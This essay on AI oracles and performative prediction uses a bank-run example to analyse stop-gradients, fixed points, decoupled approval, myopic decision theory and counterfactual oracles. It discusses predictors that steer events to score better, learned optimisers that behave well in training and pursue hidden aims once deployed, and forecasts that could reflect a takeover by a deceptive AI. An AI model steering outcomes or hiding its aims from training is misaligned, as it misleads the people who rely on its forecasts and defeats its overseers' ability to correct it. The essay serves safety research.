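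Even a scoring rule that forces near-honesty can favor one honest answer over another. Under the Brier score, the two outer fixed points of the three-depositor bank, 0.146 and 0.854, have the same expected score, but only because of symmetry. Adding one point whenever a run happens keeps the rule strictly proper, since a forecaster who cannot affect the run cannot affect the bonus. But the expected score at a fixed point p becomes p², which is 0.73 for the failing bank and 0.02 for the calm one. Deducting a point for each run instead reverses the preference. All three versions produce identical gradients on resolved questions, so a developer could pick one without noticing that, for a forecaster that counts its influence, the choice decides which banks fail.

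### Stability, and a game between two parts

The second result changes what the forecaster optimises. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. For a single published probability, p* is stable if no other forecast scores better once the event's probability is held at f(p*):

S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every p.

A performative optimum maximises S(p, f(p)), where the event depends on the forecast. Stability requires only that the forecaster would not want to change its forecast after readers had reacted to it.

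Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. If the event has probability f(p*), the only best forecast is f(p*), so p* is best exactly when p* = f(p*). At the original bank, a forecast of 1 is not stable, because it produces a risk of 0.8, and 0.8 would then have been the better forecast.

Treutlein and Hudson describe the same condition as a game between two parts of a predictor. The forecasting part chooses p and receives S(p, q). The believing part chooses q, the predictor's estimate of the event's probability, and receives −½(f(p) − q)², so its best reply is q = f(p). In a Nash equilibrium, each part gives its best reply to the other, so p = q and q = f(p), and therefore p = f(p). For the bank, p = q and q = 0.3 + 0.5p are both true only when p and q are 0.6.

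The result depends on both parts choosing at once. If the forecasting part goes first and anticipates the reply, it maximises S(p, f(p)) rather than S(p, q) for a given q, and in the bank example it announces 1. A steering predictor and an honest one can have the same beliefs about depositors and the same scoring rule, and differ only in whether the forecasting part takes the belief as given. In decision theory, the simultaneous game fits a causal agent that believes its forecast does not cause the event, and the sequential game fits an evidential agent.

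The division is a modelling device. Treutlein and Hudson note that a real network might merge the two parts into one module that takes a question and returns a forecast.

### The bank under two updates

An equilibrium is only a place where nothing pushes the forecast away. To see whether a predictor gets there, take the original bank and let η be the step size, the fraction of the slope by which each update moves the forecast. With a stop-gradient in front of the risk, the slope of the expected Brier loss is 2(p − f(p)), so the update is

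p → p − 2η(0.5p − 0.3).

Each step multiplies the distance from 0.6 by 1 − η. Without the stop-gradient, the slope is −0.1 at every forecast, and the update is

p → p + 0.1η,

until the forecast reaches 1. The table starts both from the blind forecast of 0.3, with η = 0.1.

| Updates | Forecast with stop-gradient | True risk | Forecast with full gradient | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
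| 10 | 0.495 | 0.548 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.587 | 0.594 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.598 | 0.599 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 70 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

After 30 updates, the full gradient has moved the newspaper's forecast to a point where it is perfectly accurate. Further updates move the forecast past that point at the same rate.

Adding or deducting a point per run doesn't change the stop-gradient update, which treats the event as fixed, so the forecast still goes to 0.6. With the full gradient, deducting a point per run pushes the forecast down at every value, and the newspaper ends up announcing that a run is impossible when the true risk is 0.3.

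Treutlein and Hudson prove a general convergence theorem for one probability. Let p* be a fixed point of f. Suppose that G is twice continuously differentiable at p*, that g′(p*) is above zero, that f is continuously differentiable there, and that f′(p*) is below 1. Then, if the step size α is small enough, every forecast that starts close enough to p* converges to it, with the error shrinking by at least a roughly constant factor each time. The proof looks at how one update stretches or shrinks a small error near p*. The factor is

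1 + αg′(p*)(f′(p*) − 1).

Since f′(p*) is below 1, the second term is negative, so a small enough α keeps the factor between −1 and 1. For the original bank the factor is 1 − η, as above.

The theorem has no lower limit on f′(p*), which makes small steps more reliable than full retraining. For the regulator whose chance of stepping in rises from 0 at a forecast of 0.49 to 1 at 0.51, the only correct forecast is 0.5, where f has a slope of −50. A newspaper that always printed the last observed risk would alternate between 0 and 1 forever, but the gradient update, if it starts near 0.5, converges for any η below about 0.0196. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove convergence under a stricter condition. For the Brier score, this condition requires the reaction at the fixed point to be weaker than one for one in every direction.

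### Learning from single outcomes

These updates use the true risk, which nobody observes. A newspaper sees only whether one bank fails or survives. Treutlein and Hudson show that training on such outcomes still follows the stop-gradient on average, because a recorded outcome is a constant when the score is differentiated. If the score were averaged over outcomes before being differentiated, the gradient would also include the effect of p on how often runs occur.

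The definition of regret depends on the same distinction. One version compares the newspaper with a rival forecaster who knows the risk that the newspaper's own forecast produced, and scores both on the runs that followed. If the newspaper always announces 1, the rival answers 0.8 and does better by 0.04 per bank. If the newspaper announces 0.6, the rival gains nothing. Treutlein and Hudson prove, under mild technical conditions, that average regret of this kind goes to zero exactly when the average gap between p and f(p) does, although the forecasts may keep moving between fixed points. If the rival's forecasts instead caused their own outcomes, the ranking would reverse, and a rival that announced 1 would beat the honest newspaper, which announces 0.6, by 0.04 per bank.

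A forecaster can also come close to a fixed point because it has little influence to exploit. In a simplified prediction market, each trader submits a probability, the market publishes the average weighted by capital, and each trader earns a proper score on their own number. Every trader takes their influence into account, but a trader with weight w has only a fraction w of the influence a lone trader would have. For the original bank, a lone trader would publish 1, while two equal traders settle at 0.70, ten at 0.61 and a hundred at 0.601. This assumes that the traders act separately, which might not hold if they all ran the same model.

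### A training procedure or a way of thinking

The analysis so far can be read in two ways. In the first, p is the output of a network in training, and f(p) is how often bank runs actually follow. The equations then describe a predictor whose developers keep training it on the results of its published forecasts. In the second, p is a draft forecast inside a fully trained predictor, q is its current belief about the bank, and the updates are steps in its reasoning before it answers. Treutlein and Hudson say the two readings are not strictly separate, since an agent could internally run any optimisation method that developers could use to train it.

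The readings need different evidence. On the first reading, the mathematics applies to the extent that real training resembles the mathematical model. Real training adjusts parameters that many questions share, whereas the mathematical model adjusts the forecast directly. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that learning may not converge, and that a trained predictor may pursue a different objective on new questions even if training gave it the right incentives on old ones.

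A predictor trained only on resolved questions never goes through this process. For every such question, f is flat because the forecast cannot change the event. With f′(p) = 0, the influence term disappears, and the full gradient and the stop-gradient are the same. Training on history therefore teaches the predictor nothing about 0.6 or 1. If the theorem applies to this predictor at all, it applies through the second reading.

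Treutlein and Hudson offer a conjecture about how that could happen. Training on historical data rewards having a good model of the world and matching the forecast to what the model implies. Forecasts can't change this data, so choosing them for their effects doesn't help, and the network may never learn to do so. Suppose such a predictor is then given a live question, and its world model correctly accounts for the effect of publishing the forecast. The forecasting part adjusts the forecast to match the model's belief, which itself shifts with the forecast. This is the game above, whose only equilibria are fixed points.

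The theorem supports the last step of this argument, but the earlier steps are guesses about what a network learns, and any of them could be wrong. If the believing part ignores the draft, the predictor publishes 0.3. If it updates once and stops, the predictor publishes 0.45, which is not an equilibrium. If the two parts keep adjusting, they approach 0.6, and if the forecasting part has learned to anticipate the believing part, it publishes 1. All four predictors answer 0.3 on a resolved question about the same bank. Treutlein and Hudson write that the outcome of the game depends on the cognition the AI learned in training. They show that a predictor can model its influence completely without using it to get a better score. They suggest that training on history could produce such a predictor, but do not show that it will.

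### Why a fixed-point finder is still a risk

Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracle would forecast only what it cannot influence. Among oracles that do have influence, they prefer one with a stop-gradient, partly because it doesn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal. But it may still optimise outcomes while finding a fixed point. A predictor that searches for a consistent forecast has to consider what each candidate would bring about and discard those that would not come true. The earlier essay makes the similar point that even picking a fixed point at random would involve some optimisation for something other than human interests.

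The danger grows with the range of outputs the predictor can give. The regulator prevents every run that the newspaper puts at 50% or more, so a predictor limited to a number has no consistent answer. If it can also print an explanation, it might find a consistent answer by predicting that a run is certain and including an argument that persuades the regulator not to intervene. The run then happens, and the forecast is correct. A text that calmed the depositors could be just as consistent, but nothing in the search for a consistent answer favors it.

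When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast and the details of the procedure determine which one the predictor reaches. At the three-depositor bank, small updates lead to the same forecasts as repeated retraining, 0.146 from any start below 0.5 and 0.854 from any start above it. When each update uses a single outcome, chance also matters. If the newspaper publishes 0.49 and η is 0.1, one bank run moves its forecast to 0.59 and one quiet week moves it to 0.39, so a single early bank could push all later forecasts towards panic or calm. On the second reading, the starting point is whatever first draft the network tends to produce, which may reflect training data in which most of the banks that made the news had failed.

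Arbitrary selection is better than selection by a hostile goal, but it offers no protection against a bad fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such predictors only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. If the slope of f stays between −L and L for some L below 1, there is only one fixed point, but it may not be desirable. The original bank, for example, has one fixed point, and publishing it doubles the risk of a run, which would be 0.3 if the newspaper printed nothing. Checking that a fixed point is unique or desirable also requires knowing f, and in Oesterheld and colleagues' setting f is available to the forecaster but not to the people who consult it.

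### Training methods that undo the cut

A developer can lose the stop-gradient without changing the scoring rule by using policy-gradient training, which tries different forecasts and reinforces those that scored better. Suppose a newspaper's predictor publishes 0.55 for half of its banks and 0.65 for the rest, and all of them are like the original bank. The lower forecast has an expected loss of 0.245 and the higher one 0.235, so training favours 0.65, although each forecast is 0.025 away from the true risk for its banks. Training with the stop-gradient would have moved the two forecasts towards each other.

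Treutlein and Hudson suggest decoupled approval, a reinforcement learning technique that can restore the separation between a forecast's score and its influence. It would draw two forecasts independently, publish one and score the other against the outcome. In the example, the average risk is then 0.6 whatever the scored forecast is, so 0.55 and 0.65 score equally well and training favours neither. This matters for language models that learn forecasting by reinforcement, if their developers ever score them on published answers.

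A learned table of scores fails for a similar reason. The predictor tries forecasts at random, records the average score for each, and then publishes the forecast with the best average. At the bank, the entries approach losses of 0.27 for 0.3, 0.24 for 0.6 and 0.20 for 1. Each entry is accurate, but because 1 has the lowest loss, the predictor learns to announce the run. Some methods in the performative-prediction literature deliberately estimate the influence term, because they are designed to minimize loss.

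Hyperparameter search, an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, can undo the effect of a stop-gradient. If a developer chooses between learning algorithms by their scores on live banks, those with a stop-gradient will be discarded because they settle at a higher loss.

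## Why training without influence leaves behaviour under influence open, 2022 to 2023

Training on live banks moves a forecast towards 0.6 with a stop-gradient and towards 1 without one. Training only on resolved questions does neither. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on past data neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its own influence into account. The forecast that the predictor publishes for its first live bank therefore depends on how the network generalises from resolved questions to a kind of question it was never trained on.

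### A parameter that training never touches

A small example shows why more historical data would not help. Suppose a network works out two numbers for each bank: q, the probability of a run if nobody reads a forecast, and k, the amount by which each point of published forecast raises that probability. It then publishes

p = q / (1 − λk),

where λ is one of the network's parameters. If λ is 0, the network ignores its influence, and if λ is 1, it publishes the fixed point. At the original bank, where q is 0.3 and k is 0.5, a λ of 0 gives 0.3, a λ of 0.5 gives 0.4 and a λ of 1 gives 0.6.

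On a resolved question the forecast comes too late to affect anything, so k is 0 and the network answers q whatever λ is. The slope of the loss with respect to λ is therefore zero on every training question, and λ stays at its initial value however many resolved questions the training set contains.

Two other things could still change λ. The first is weight decay, which many training programs use to shrink every parameter slightly at each step. If the network used λ for nothing else, weight decay would slowly bring it to 0 and leave a blind predictor. The second is historical data, which include other people's published forecasts, such as polls that shifted votes. The network may well use λ to account for these too. To predict an election after a poll showing P, it would compute q + λkP, which is accurate only if λ is 1. If it handles its own forecasts with the same computation, training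 on those old polls also makes it allow for its own influence.

Hubinger and colleagues mention a closer case, in which an earlier version of the same model influenced some of the training data. The earlier version's forecasts are nearly the new model's own. Whether the new model treats them as its own depends on the network's internal organisation, which researchers cannot determine from its training loss.

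### Policies that agree on every old question

Training a predictor on old questions leaves more of its behaviour open than how it uses its influence. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein describe several policies that would score identically on a historical dataset but behave differently in use.

A predictor might aim for accuracy on the present question alone, or on all the questions it will ever answer. The second aim has more than one version. If an easy question has a loss of 0.1, a predictor that maximizes the sum of 1 minus the loss gains 0.9 from each extra easy question, so it benefits from prompting people to ask more of them. A predictor that minimizes the sum of its losses does 0.1 worse with each one, so it benefits from discouraging questions altogether. Both give the same answers in training because a dataset has a fixed number of questions.

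A predictor might also care about either its expected score when it answers or its actual score once the question resolves. Suppose that on Monday it gives a bank a 10% risk of a run, and on Wednesday somebody asks it whether the bank's accounts look sound. Only a predictor that cares about the final score of Monday's forecast has a reason to distort Wednesday's answer. When a question has already resolved, a predictor has no such chance to affect its score with a later answer.

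Finally, a predictor might report what it believes or whatever has the best expected score. Hudson and Treutlein imagine a question where predicting either an 80% or a 30% chance of an outcome would be self-fulfilling. The expected Brier losses are 0.16 and 0.21, so a predictor that maximises its expected score answers 80%. If a predictor simply reports its beliefs, something other than the score has to determine which answer it gives.

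Consequence-blindness would remove most of these worries, because a consequence-blind predictor treats the rest of the world as constant while it chooses its answer. But Hudson and Treutlein think this property is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to train for it. They are more hopeful about myopia, a narrower property that means a predictor considers only the question in front of it. When a reader objected that oracles would obviously be myopic, Hudson agreed that this was more likely than not but replied that "there is no gradient pushing towards it".

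Blindness may not come naturally, partly because it requires a predictor to ignore many things. A forecast can affect events through the people who read it and through other AI systems that have guessed what it will be. It can also change which questions people ask next. A predictor might treat its answer as evidence about what similar models are answering elsewhere, and choose it partly for that reason. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar list, which they call incomplete, and conclude that nobody knows whether realistic training would favour a predictor that ignores every item.

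Blindness also doesn't guarantee the answer 0.3. Like Maxwell's dualist, a predictor may know that the newspaper uses an AI system without recognising that system as itself. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a sophisticated enough predictor could still model that system recursively until it reached a fixed point, which is 0.6 for the original bank. If it cut the recursion short by assuming that the system always prints 0.5, it would publish 0.55. In both cases its answer depends on a model of its forecast's effects, even though it doesn't choose the forecast for those effects.

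### Whether ordinary language-model training is already blind

The July 2023 essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* seems at first to disagree with this. It calls training language models on human text consequence-blind, because the text exists before the model predicts it. A model's prediction should therefore depend only on how likely the text is to appear in the training data.

This claim is about the training goal, and it agrees with the causal diagrams, which show no path from a forecast through the event to the score. The goal doesn't specify how to answer a live question, which has no training text to match. The essay warns that a goal ignoring a forecast's influence may still produce a model that takes it into account. It adds that the argument partly fails once the training text includes language model output, as more and more of it does.

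The essay is more useful for separating influence from preparation. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, calculations made at one word remain available at later words. Training adjusts the earlier calculations to help with the later predictions, so a model may give up a little accuracy on an easy word to prepare for a hard one. The essay reports informal experiments that used stop-gradients to block this adjustment in four models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and compared them with four ordinary transformers. The modified models predicted slightly worse at the smallest size, and the gap widened as the models grew. The essay gives no figures and calls the tests preliminary.

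Caspar Oesterheld's comment on the essay shows why training a model to look ahead in this way does not push it to steer. Suppose a model predicts two words. Whenever the first is 0, the second is also 0, but when the first is 1, the second is hard to predict. If its first prediction influenced the text, the model could make the second word easier to predict by predicting 0 for the first. In training, however, the second prediction starts from the true first word, whatever the model predicted. If the first word is really 0 half of the time, giving it a 90% chance raises the log loss on that word from 0.69 to 1.20 and does not lower the loss on the second. Training therefore encourages preparation and discourages this kind of steering. Oesterheld adds the usual caveat that the training method's biases could still favour a model that understands its situation and is extremely far-sighted.

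### The argument from generality

In 2022 an online debate took up that caveat. One side argued that a capable predictor would probably use its influence even if training had never rewarded it for doing so. It reasoned that hard prediction tasks favour general problem-solving over fixed rules. A general predictor makes many small decisions on the way to an answer, such as which part of the input to examine, which calculation to run next and when to stop, and training shapes all of them to serve accuracy. If the predictor then discovered a new way to be accurate, such as influencing its readers, it would naturally extend those habits and use it.

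The first half of this argument has some support. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, so it is not an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues examine when training would produce a network that is an optimiser.

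Its simplest model treats training as a budget of P bits of selection. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs c(x) of them, and training spreads the rest over N situations that each need a different policy. The selection behind each decision is then

(P − c(x))/N + x.

This is greatest where c′(x) = N, so search is worth learning until one more bit of it requires N bits of training. More search is worth learning when situations are more varied, and forecasting questions vary enormously. The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They add that people plan, and a network that can reason about planning may be able to reuse the same machinery to plan. This reason applies especially to forecasting.

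In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues observe that a predictor asked what will appear on an internet forum tomorrow cannot model the whole world in detail, so it has to manage its own time and attention. They think any competent predictor will in practice be an optimiser to some degree.

The second half of the argument, from managing calculations to managing readers, is less secure. A network choosing which article to examine next compares articles by what they reveal about the bank. To manage readers, it would also have to compare possible forecasts by what they would cause. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a separate danger, in which a predictor comes to treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions. They hope the right boundary between a model and the world is also the more natural one for a network to learn. But they expect behavioural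 tests to have trouble revealing which boundary it has learned, unless the testers can deceive the model about its situation.

### What happens to a half-formed steerer

The other side of the debate replied that gradient descent builds networks by small improvements. A predictor that steered flawlessly would have to develop from one that steered clumsily, and the clumsy one would sometimes treat a training question as live. Distorting its answer would then reduce its accuracy with no compensating gain, so training would weaken whatever caused the distortion. *Risks from Learned Optimization* states the general principle as reachability, meaning that training finds an algorithm only if performance improves at nearly every step along some path to it.

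The original bank can show when this reply works. Let s be the strength of steering, so that a predictor that takes a question to be live answers 0.3 + 0.7s. Let e be the share of training questions that it wrongly takes to be live. Each mistake adds (0.7s)² to the loss, so the average extra loss is

0.49es².

Training can reduce this by weakening the steering or reducing the mistakes. The slope is 0.98es with respect to s and 0.49s² with respect to e. If both respond equally to training and the steps are small, s² − 2e² stays constant as s and e fall, and the process ends when either reaches zero.

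| Steering at the start | Mistakes at the start | Steering at the end | Mistakes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0 |

In the first two rows the reply is right, and training removes a weak habit of steering from a predictor that cannot tell training from use. In the third row the habit starts out strong enough that training mostly improves its timing. In the fourth row even a weak habit survives, because the predictor rarely mistakes training for use and so rarely exposes the habit. That row may be the realistic one for resolved questions, since a question about a bank that failed in 2008 is easy to recognise as old.

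Steering does not increase in any row. Training on old questions can preserve an existing habit of steering, but it cannot create one through reward. The habit must have another source, and the argument from generality is an attempt to identify it.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) describe two similar outcomes for networks that have acquired an aim of their own. If the network pursues its own aim and the training objective together, or misjudges when it is safe to pursue its own, training keeps changing that aim. They expect this stage to be unstable. As the network becomes more competent, either its aim comes to match the objective, or it stops acting on its aim during training. In the second case the aim no longer affects the scored answers, so training changes it only through random drift and any general pressure towards simpler or faster networks.

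The critic also extended the reply to predictors that developers keep retraining on live results, where training pushes only towards performative stability. The first side objected that a predictor could reach stability by taking over its source of data and replacing it with fair coin flips, since no other forecast could then beat 0.5. The critic answered that training would not lead there. If a predictor had replaced the data with a coin that lands heads 52% of the time, small corrections would move its forecast to 0.52, but none of them would make the coin fairer.

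### Steering without the means to steer

In reply to the point about clumsy steerers, the first side argued that a steerer need never be clumsy. While it is too weak to see how a forecast could influence anything, the best it can do is predict honestly, so it behaves exactly like a benign predictor. By the time it understands how to influence readers, it also understands that no one reads its answers to training questions. It can then work out how to use its influence at the first opportunity, without any practice.

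*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes systems that behave well only because of some limitation. Its example is a cleaning robot that aims to reduce the amount of stuff in existence and is useful only as long as it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. Similarly, a predictor could have a good record only because it has not learned how to steer outcomes.

According to the rejoinder, s stays at zero until e is close to zero. This is possible, but it depends on what the network learns first. A predictor that learned about influence from old newspapers before it learned to recognise its own training questions would pass through a stage where s was above zero and e was not yet close to zero. This would raise its training loss, so training could correct the behaviour.

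How much the predictor has to understand depends on why it steers. The 2019 paper sets three conditions for a network to deliberately behave well in training to protect its own aim. The aim must extend beyond the next change to the network's parameters, and the network must know what training selects for and expect the selection to end. The paper illustrates this with a robot on a small grid that is rewarded in training for reaching corner A but aims to reach corner B. Only the first two of five rounds can change the robot. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its aim and it reaches B only once. It can reach B three times by going to A in the first two rounds, and this serves its aim better only because the aim covers all five rounds.

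A predictor that steers for accuracy on the question in front of it does not need to hide anything or wait. It answers 0.3 on an old question because its answer cannot change the event, but 1 on a question about a bank that is still operating, because there its answer can affect what happens. The rejoinder is therefore more convincing for this simple score-maximiser than for a patient schemer, although the score-maximiser still has to recognise that its answer will have readers.

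A predictor could learn about its own situation from its work. The 2019 paper gives the example of a system that forecasts technology shares and receives news about AI to improve its forecasts, which may also teach it about its own situation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* estimates that such knowledge helps only slightly with predicting text, for instance by helping a model anticipate how people selected its training data or what AI companies will do. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect predictors to lack this knowledge for longer than models trained in other ways, but not permanently.

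### One hypothesis among many

The critic's other objection was that a good training record is no evidence for steering in particular. A network that forecasts well in training but crashes in use would have the same record, and so would one that answers every live question with a picture of a paperclip. Nobody expects either of these, so the critic asked why anyone should expect a network that steers.

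The objection is sound, and it also applies to a network that forecasts well in training and is blind in use. Expecting one of these networks more than the others requires a reason beyond the data. The usual reason is simplicity, since neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data. If each extra bit in a policy's description halved its probability, a policy that needed ten more bits than another would be about a thousand times less likely. The crashing network is relatively unlikely by this standard, because it needs a rule for detecting real use and a routine for crashing, neither of which helps in training.

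Hudson and Treutlein argue that simplicity favours honest reporting. An honest predictor and a score-maximiser both have to estimate the probability of the event, but the score-maximiser also has to calculate which report would score best. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report in training is always the estimate itself, so the extra calculation doesn't improve the score. This seems a fair reason to expect honest reports, but it is weaker for a network that already contains a general search procedure and could direct it at the score with a few extra bits. The argument also leaves open what the predictor will report once its reports can influence the event, because its estimate may or may not take that influence into account.

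A second argument from simplicity concerns the network's aims. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about learned aims in general. Many aims fit the training data, and some are simpler than the intended one, so most networks that do well will have an unintended aim. For example, if every door in a training maze is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek red things, and it will then walk past a blue door to reach a red object that isn't a door.

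*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that prediction is a favourable exception because, to a system that understands the world, it is much simpler to describe than a goal such as satisfying human preferences. Nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in understanding the world, which every capable model has to do anyway. A network therefore saves little by adopting some other simple aim and predicting well only as a means to it.

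A predictor's target must still be specified, and it is less clear that simplicity favours one target over another. In the camera comparison, a model must represent what its camera will show in new circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues describe one model that predicts what the training data would contain if the present question were part of training. At the bank, this model would answer 0.3, because nobody reads the forecast in training. They describe another that maximises its long-run accuracy on the questions it will really face, and this model has an incentive to influence outcomes. Both aims are short to state and fit past data equally well, so simplicity favours one over the other only weakly, if at all.

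These arguments make an elaborate hidden aim less likely in a pure predictor than in a system trained to act. They are less useful for judging whether a predictor will ignore its own influence, model it honestly or use it to make its predictions more accurate, because all three are forms of prediction. According to the 2019 paper, nobody understands the simplicity preferences of real training methods well enough to say how strongly they favour optimisers.

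### What past records can reveal about influence

A predictor needs a rough estimate of the size of its influence before it can use that influence or allow for it in its predictions. Statisticians can say fairly precisely when past data contain this information. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call an effect identifiable if, under stated assumptions, only one account of it would fit unlimited records.

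Suppose x measures a bank's weakness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the risk of a run after a published forecast p is 0.3x + 0.5p. For years a newspaper has published p = 0.6x, and runs have occurred with frequency 0.6x, so every forecast has been exactly right. But any formula ax + bp with a + 0.6b = 0.6 fits these records. The forecasts might have no effect (a = 0.6, b = 0) or be the only cause of runs (a = 0, b = 1). If the newspaper began to publish 0 for every bank, the weakest banks would have a risk of 0.6 under the first formula and 0 under the second. Their true risk would be 0.3.

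Random variation in the forecasts would separate the two accounts, and so would a forecasting formula more complicated than it needs to be. Suppose the newspaper had published p = 0.4x + 0.2x², where x is the bank's weakness, and the resulting risk of a run was 0.5x + 0.1x². If weakness directly affects the risk only linearly, the x² term in the risk must come from the forecasts. Writing the risk as ax + bp and matching terms gives 0.2b = 0.1 and a + 0.4b = 0.5, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.3. This result depends on the assumption that the direct effect is linear. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think the method can often be applied to large machine learning models, because their formulas tend to be more complex than the process they describe.

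The researchers tested these conditions on census records of people's incomes, with simulated effects of published predictions. One model used each person's features and the published prediction, and the other used only the features. The researchers evaluated both on data from a new forecaster. When the old predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, the first model attributed the whole outcome to them and did worse than the second. When the researchers added even a little noise to the old predictions, rounded them, or made their formula more flexible, the first model did about as well as one trained directly on the new forecaster's data.

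All of this requires a record of the forecasts. If the records contain only features and outcomes, a model learns the risk as it was under the old forecaster. Under squared error, its extra loss with a new forecaster is the square of the influence times the average squared difference between the two sets of forecasts. If the newspaper used to publish 0.6 for the original bank and now publishes 0.3, a model trained on the old records still predicts a risk of 0.6. With an influence of 0.5, the true risk is now 0.45, and the extra loss is 0.5² × 0.3², or 0.0225. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that datasets with logged predictions are scarce.

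For a predictor trained on resolved questions, the relevant records are of other people's forecasts, such as polls, credit ratings and analysts' notes. It might learn from them how strongly depositors react to a credible warning. It could also learn this from written accounts of past bank runs. Those accounts need not meet any statistical condition, but they may be wrong. Either way, it would have to assume that readers will treat its own forecasts like the ones in the records.

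The assumption becomes riskier as the forecast moves away from what the records cover. In the census experiments, errors grew as the new forecasts differed more from the old ones, and the researchers advise changing a published model gradually. Few newspapers have printed a forecast as extreme as a certain bank run. A steering predictor would have to rely on its influence function well outside the range of its data, while a predictor looking for the fixed point at 0.6 might stay within it. The method also assumes that a forecast affects only the bank it concerns. If a warning about one bank makes depositors nervous about another, changing one forecast has a different effect from replacing the whole forecaster.

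Even perfect knowledge of its influence would not determine how a predictor uses that influence. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues train their model to predict what would happen to the bank if the newspaper published p, with p supplied from outside. This is ordinary prediction, and accurate records are all that is needed to reward it. The model never chooses p. Better records of past forecasts would improve a predictor's estimate of what publishing 0.3, 0.6 or 1 would do to the bank, but would not reward it for publishing one instead of another.

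## Attempts to remove the influence when the predictor is used, 2021 to 2025

Training on resolved questions does not determine whether a predictor will publish 0.3, 0.6 or 1 for the original bank. From 2021, several researchers looked for ways to settle this when the predictor is used. The earliest proposal has the predictor reason as though its forecast had no effect on readers, so that it cannot choose the forecast for that effect.

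### An agent that thinks nobody will react

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action with the best effects according to its causal model of the world. At the original bank, such an agent would announce that a run is certain if it wanted the lowest Brier loss. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) describes a variant called lonely causal decision theory. Before comparing its options, the agent cuts the last link in every causal path in its model from its current decision to anyone else's decision or to its own later ones. It then compares the options as if everyone would react the same way to all of them.

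The agent still has to predict what other people will do, so it holds a fixed probability distribution over its own action and assumes that they respond to that distribution. Suppose a predictor expects to publish m on average. In its cut model, the risk of a run is 0.3 + 0.5m whatever it actually publishes, so that is also its best-scoring forecast. A predictor that expects to publish 0.3 publishes 0.45, and one that expects to publish 0.6 publishes 0.6. The predictor never expects a better score from announcing that a run is certain, because it doesn't think the announcement would make a run more likely.

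This removes the motive for steering, but the forecast now depends on the agent's expectation, m, and the essay does not settle how the agent should form it. At the three-depositor bank, a predictor that expects to publish 0.146 or 0.854 will publish whichever number it expects.

The agent makes its cuts only while deciding, so it can still learn how people really react. Joe Collman, commenting on the essay, objected that the cut model can contradict itself. If the agent burns somebody's kite, it may be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Evan Hubinger accepted the contradiction because it appears only at decision time and the theory has a different purpose. An agent that thinks it cannot influence its overseers has no reason to behave well for their benefit, so if it is going to misbehave in use, it will also misbehave in training, where developers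 can see and correct the problem.

That reply is weaker for a predictor trained only on old questions. A forecast about a bank that failed in 2008 cannot affect what happened to the bank, so developers would have to test the predictor on live questions or convincing imitations of them.

The cuts also depend on the agent's model marking people as agents. If the model represents the depositors only as a curve relating forecasts to withdrawals, it contains no decision to cut, and the predictor can still announce that a run is certain. Even when the model marks people correctly, the agent can sometimes affect outcomes without influencing anyone's decision. Collman imagined an agent that secretly rewires two buttons before a person presses one, which changes what the person's choice does but not the choice itself. A forecast could work in the same way if it also went to software that freezes withdrawals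 when the published risk passes some level.

Lonely causal decision theory is too restrictive for many jobs. An agent that follows it has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it thinks the request would change nothing. This limits a predictor less, since forecasting doesn't require it to persuade anyone. The larger obstacle is getting a network to reason this way. Hubinger and colleagues mention the theory as one route to consequence-blindness, but they think that controlling which decision theory a predictor learns would be extremely difficult. They also think "decision theory" may not be the right description of how a predictor relates to its forecasts.

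### Forecasts from a world where nobody reads them

Users can instead leave the predictor's reasoning alone and change the question. The newspaper could ask how likely a run would be if nobody read the answer. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded when nobody reads its answer, but here that condition is only part of the question, and the predictor has to work out what it implies.

Asking a predictor to assume that people will ignore it is difficult because the predictor treats that condition as evidence. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that discovering buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. Similarly, people rarely ignore useful forecasts, so a world where they ignore a powerful predictor needs an explanation. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the explanation could be that a deceptive AI has already taken over.

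As an invented example, suppose the predictor gives a hidden takeover a probability of 1 in 10,000. Without a takeover, people ignore its answer one time in 1,000, and after a takeover they always ignore it. Given that people ignored the answer, the predictor's probability of a takeover rises to about 9%. Its forecast for the bank would then partly describe a world run by a hostile AI, and a longer answer might contain text that such an AI would write.

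Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a random draw. People commit in advance to ignoring the answer if a random number generator gives a certain result, then have the predictor forecast what happens if that result comes up. If the draw hides one answer in 100 with or without a takeover, the fact that it hid this one doesn't change the probability of a takeover, which stays at 1 in 10,000. But this works only if the predictor treats the draw as random, and no observation can guarantee that it does. If it assumes a hostile AI would have rigged the draw to hide the answer every time, the probability rises to about 1%.

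An unlikely draw could also make people in the predicted world suspect that they are living in a simulation and act differently. The predictor might come to suspect that its own data come from a simulation. Whoever it imagines running that simulation could then influence its forecasts by deciding what happens next.

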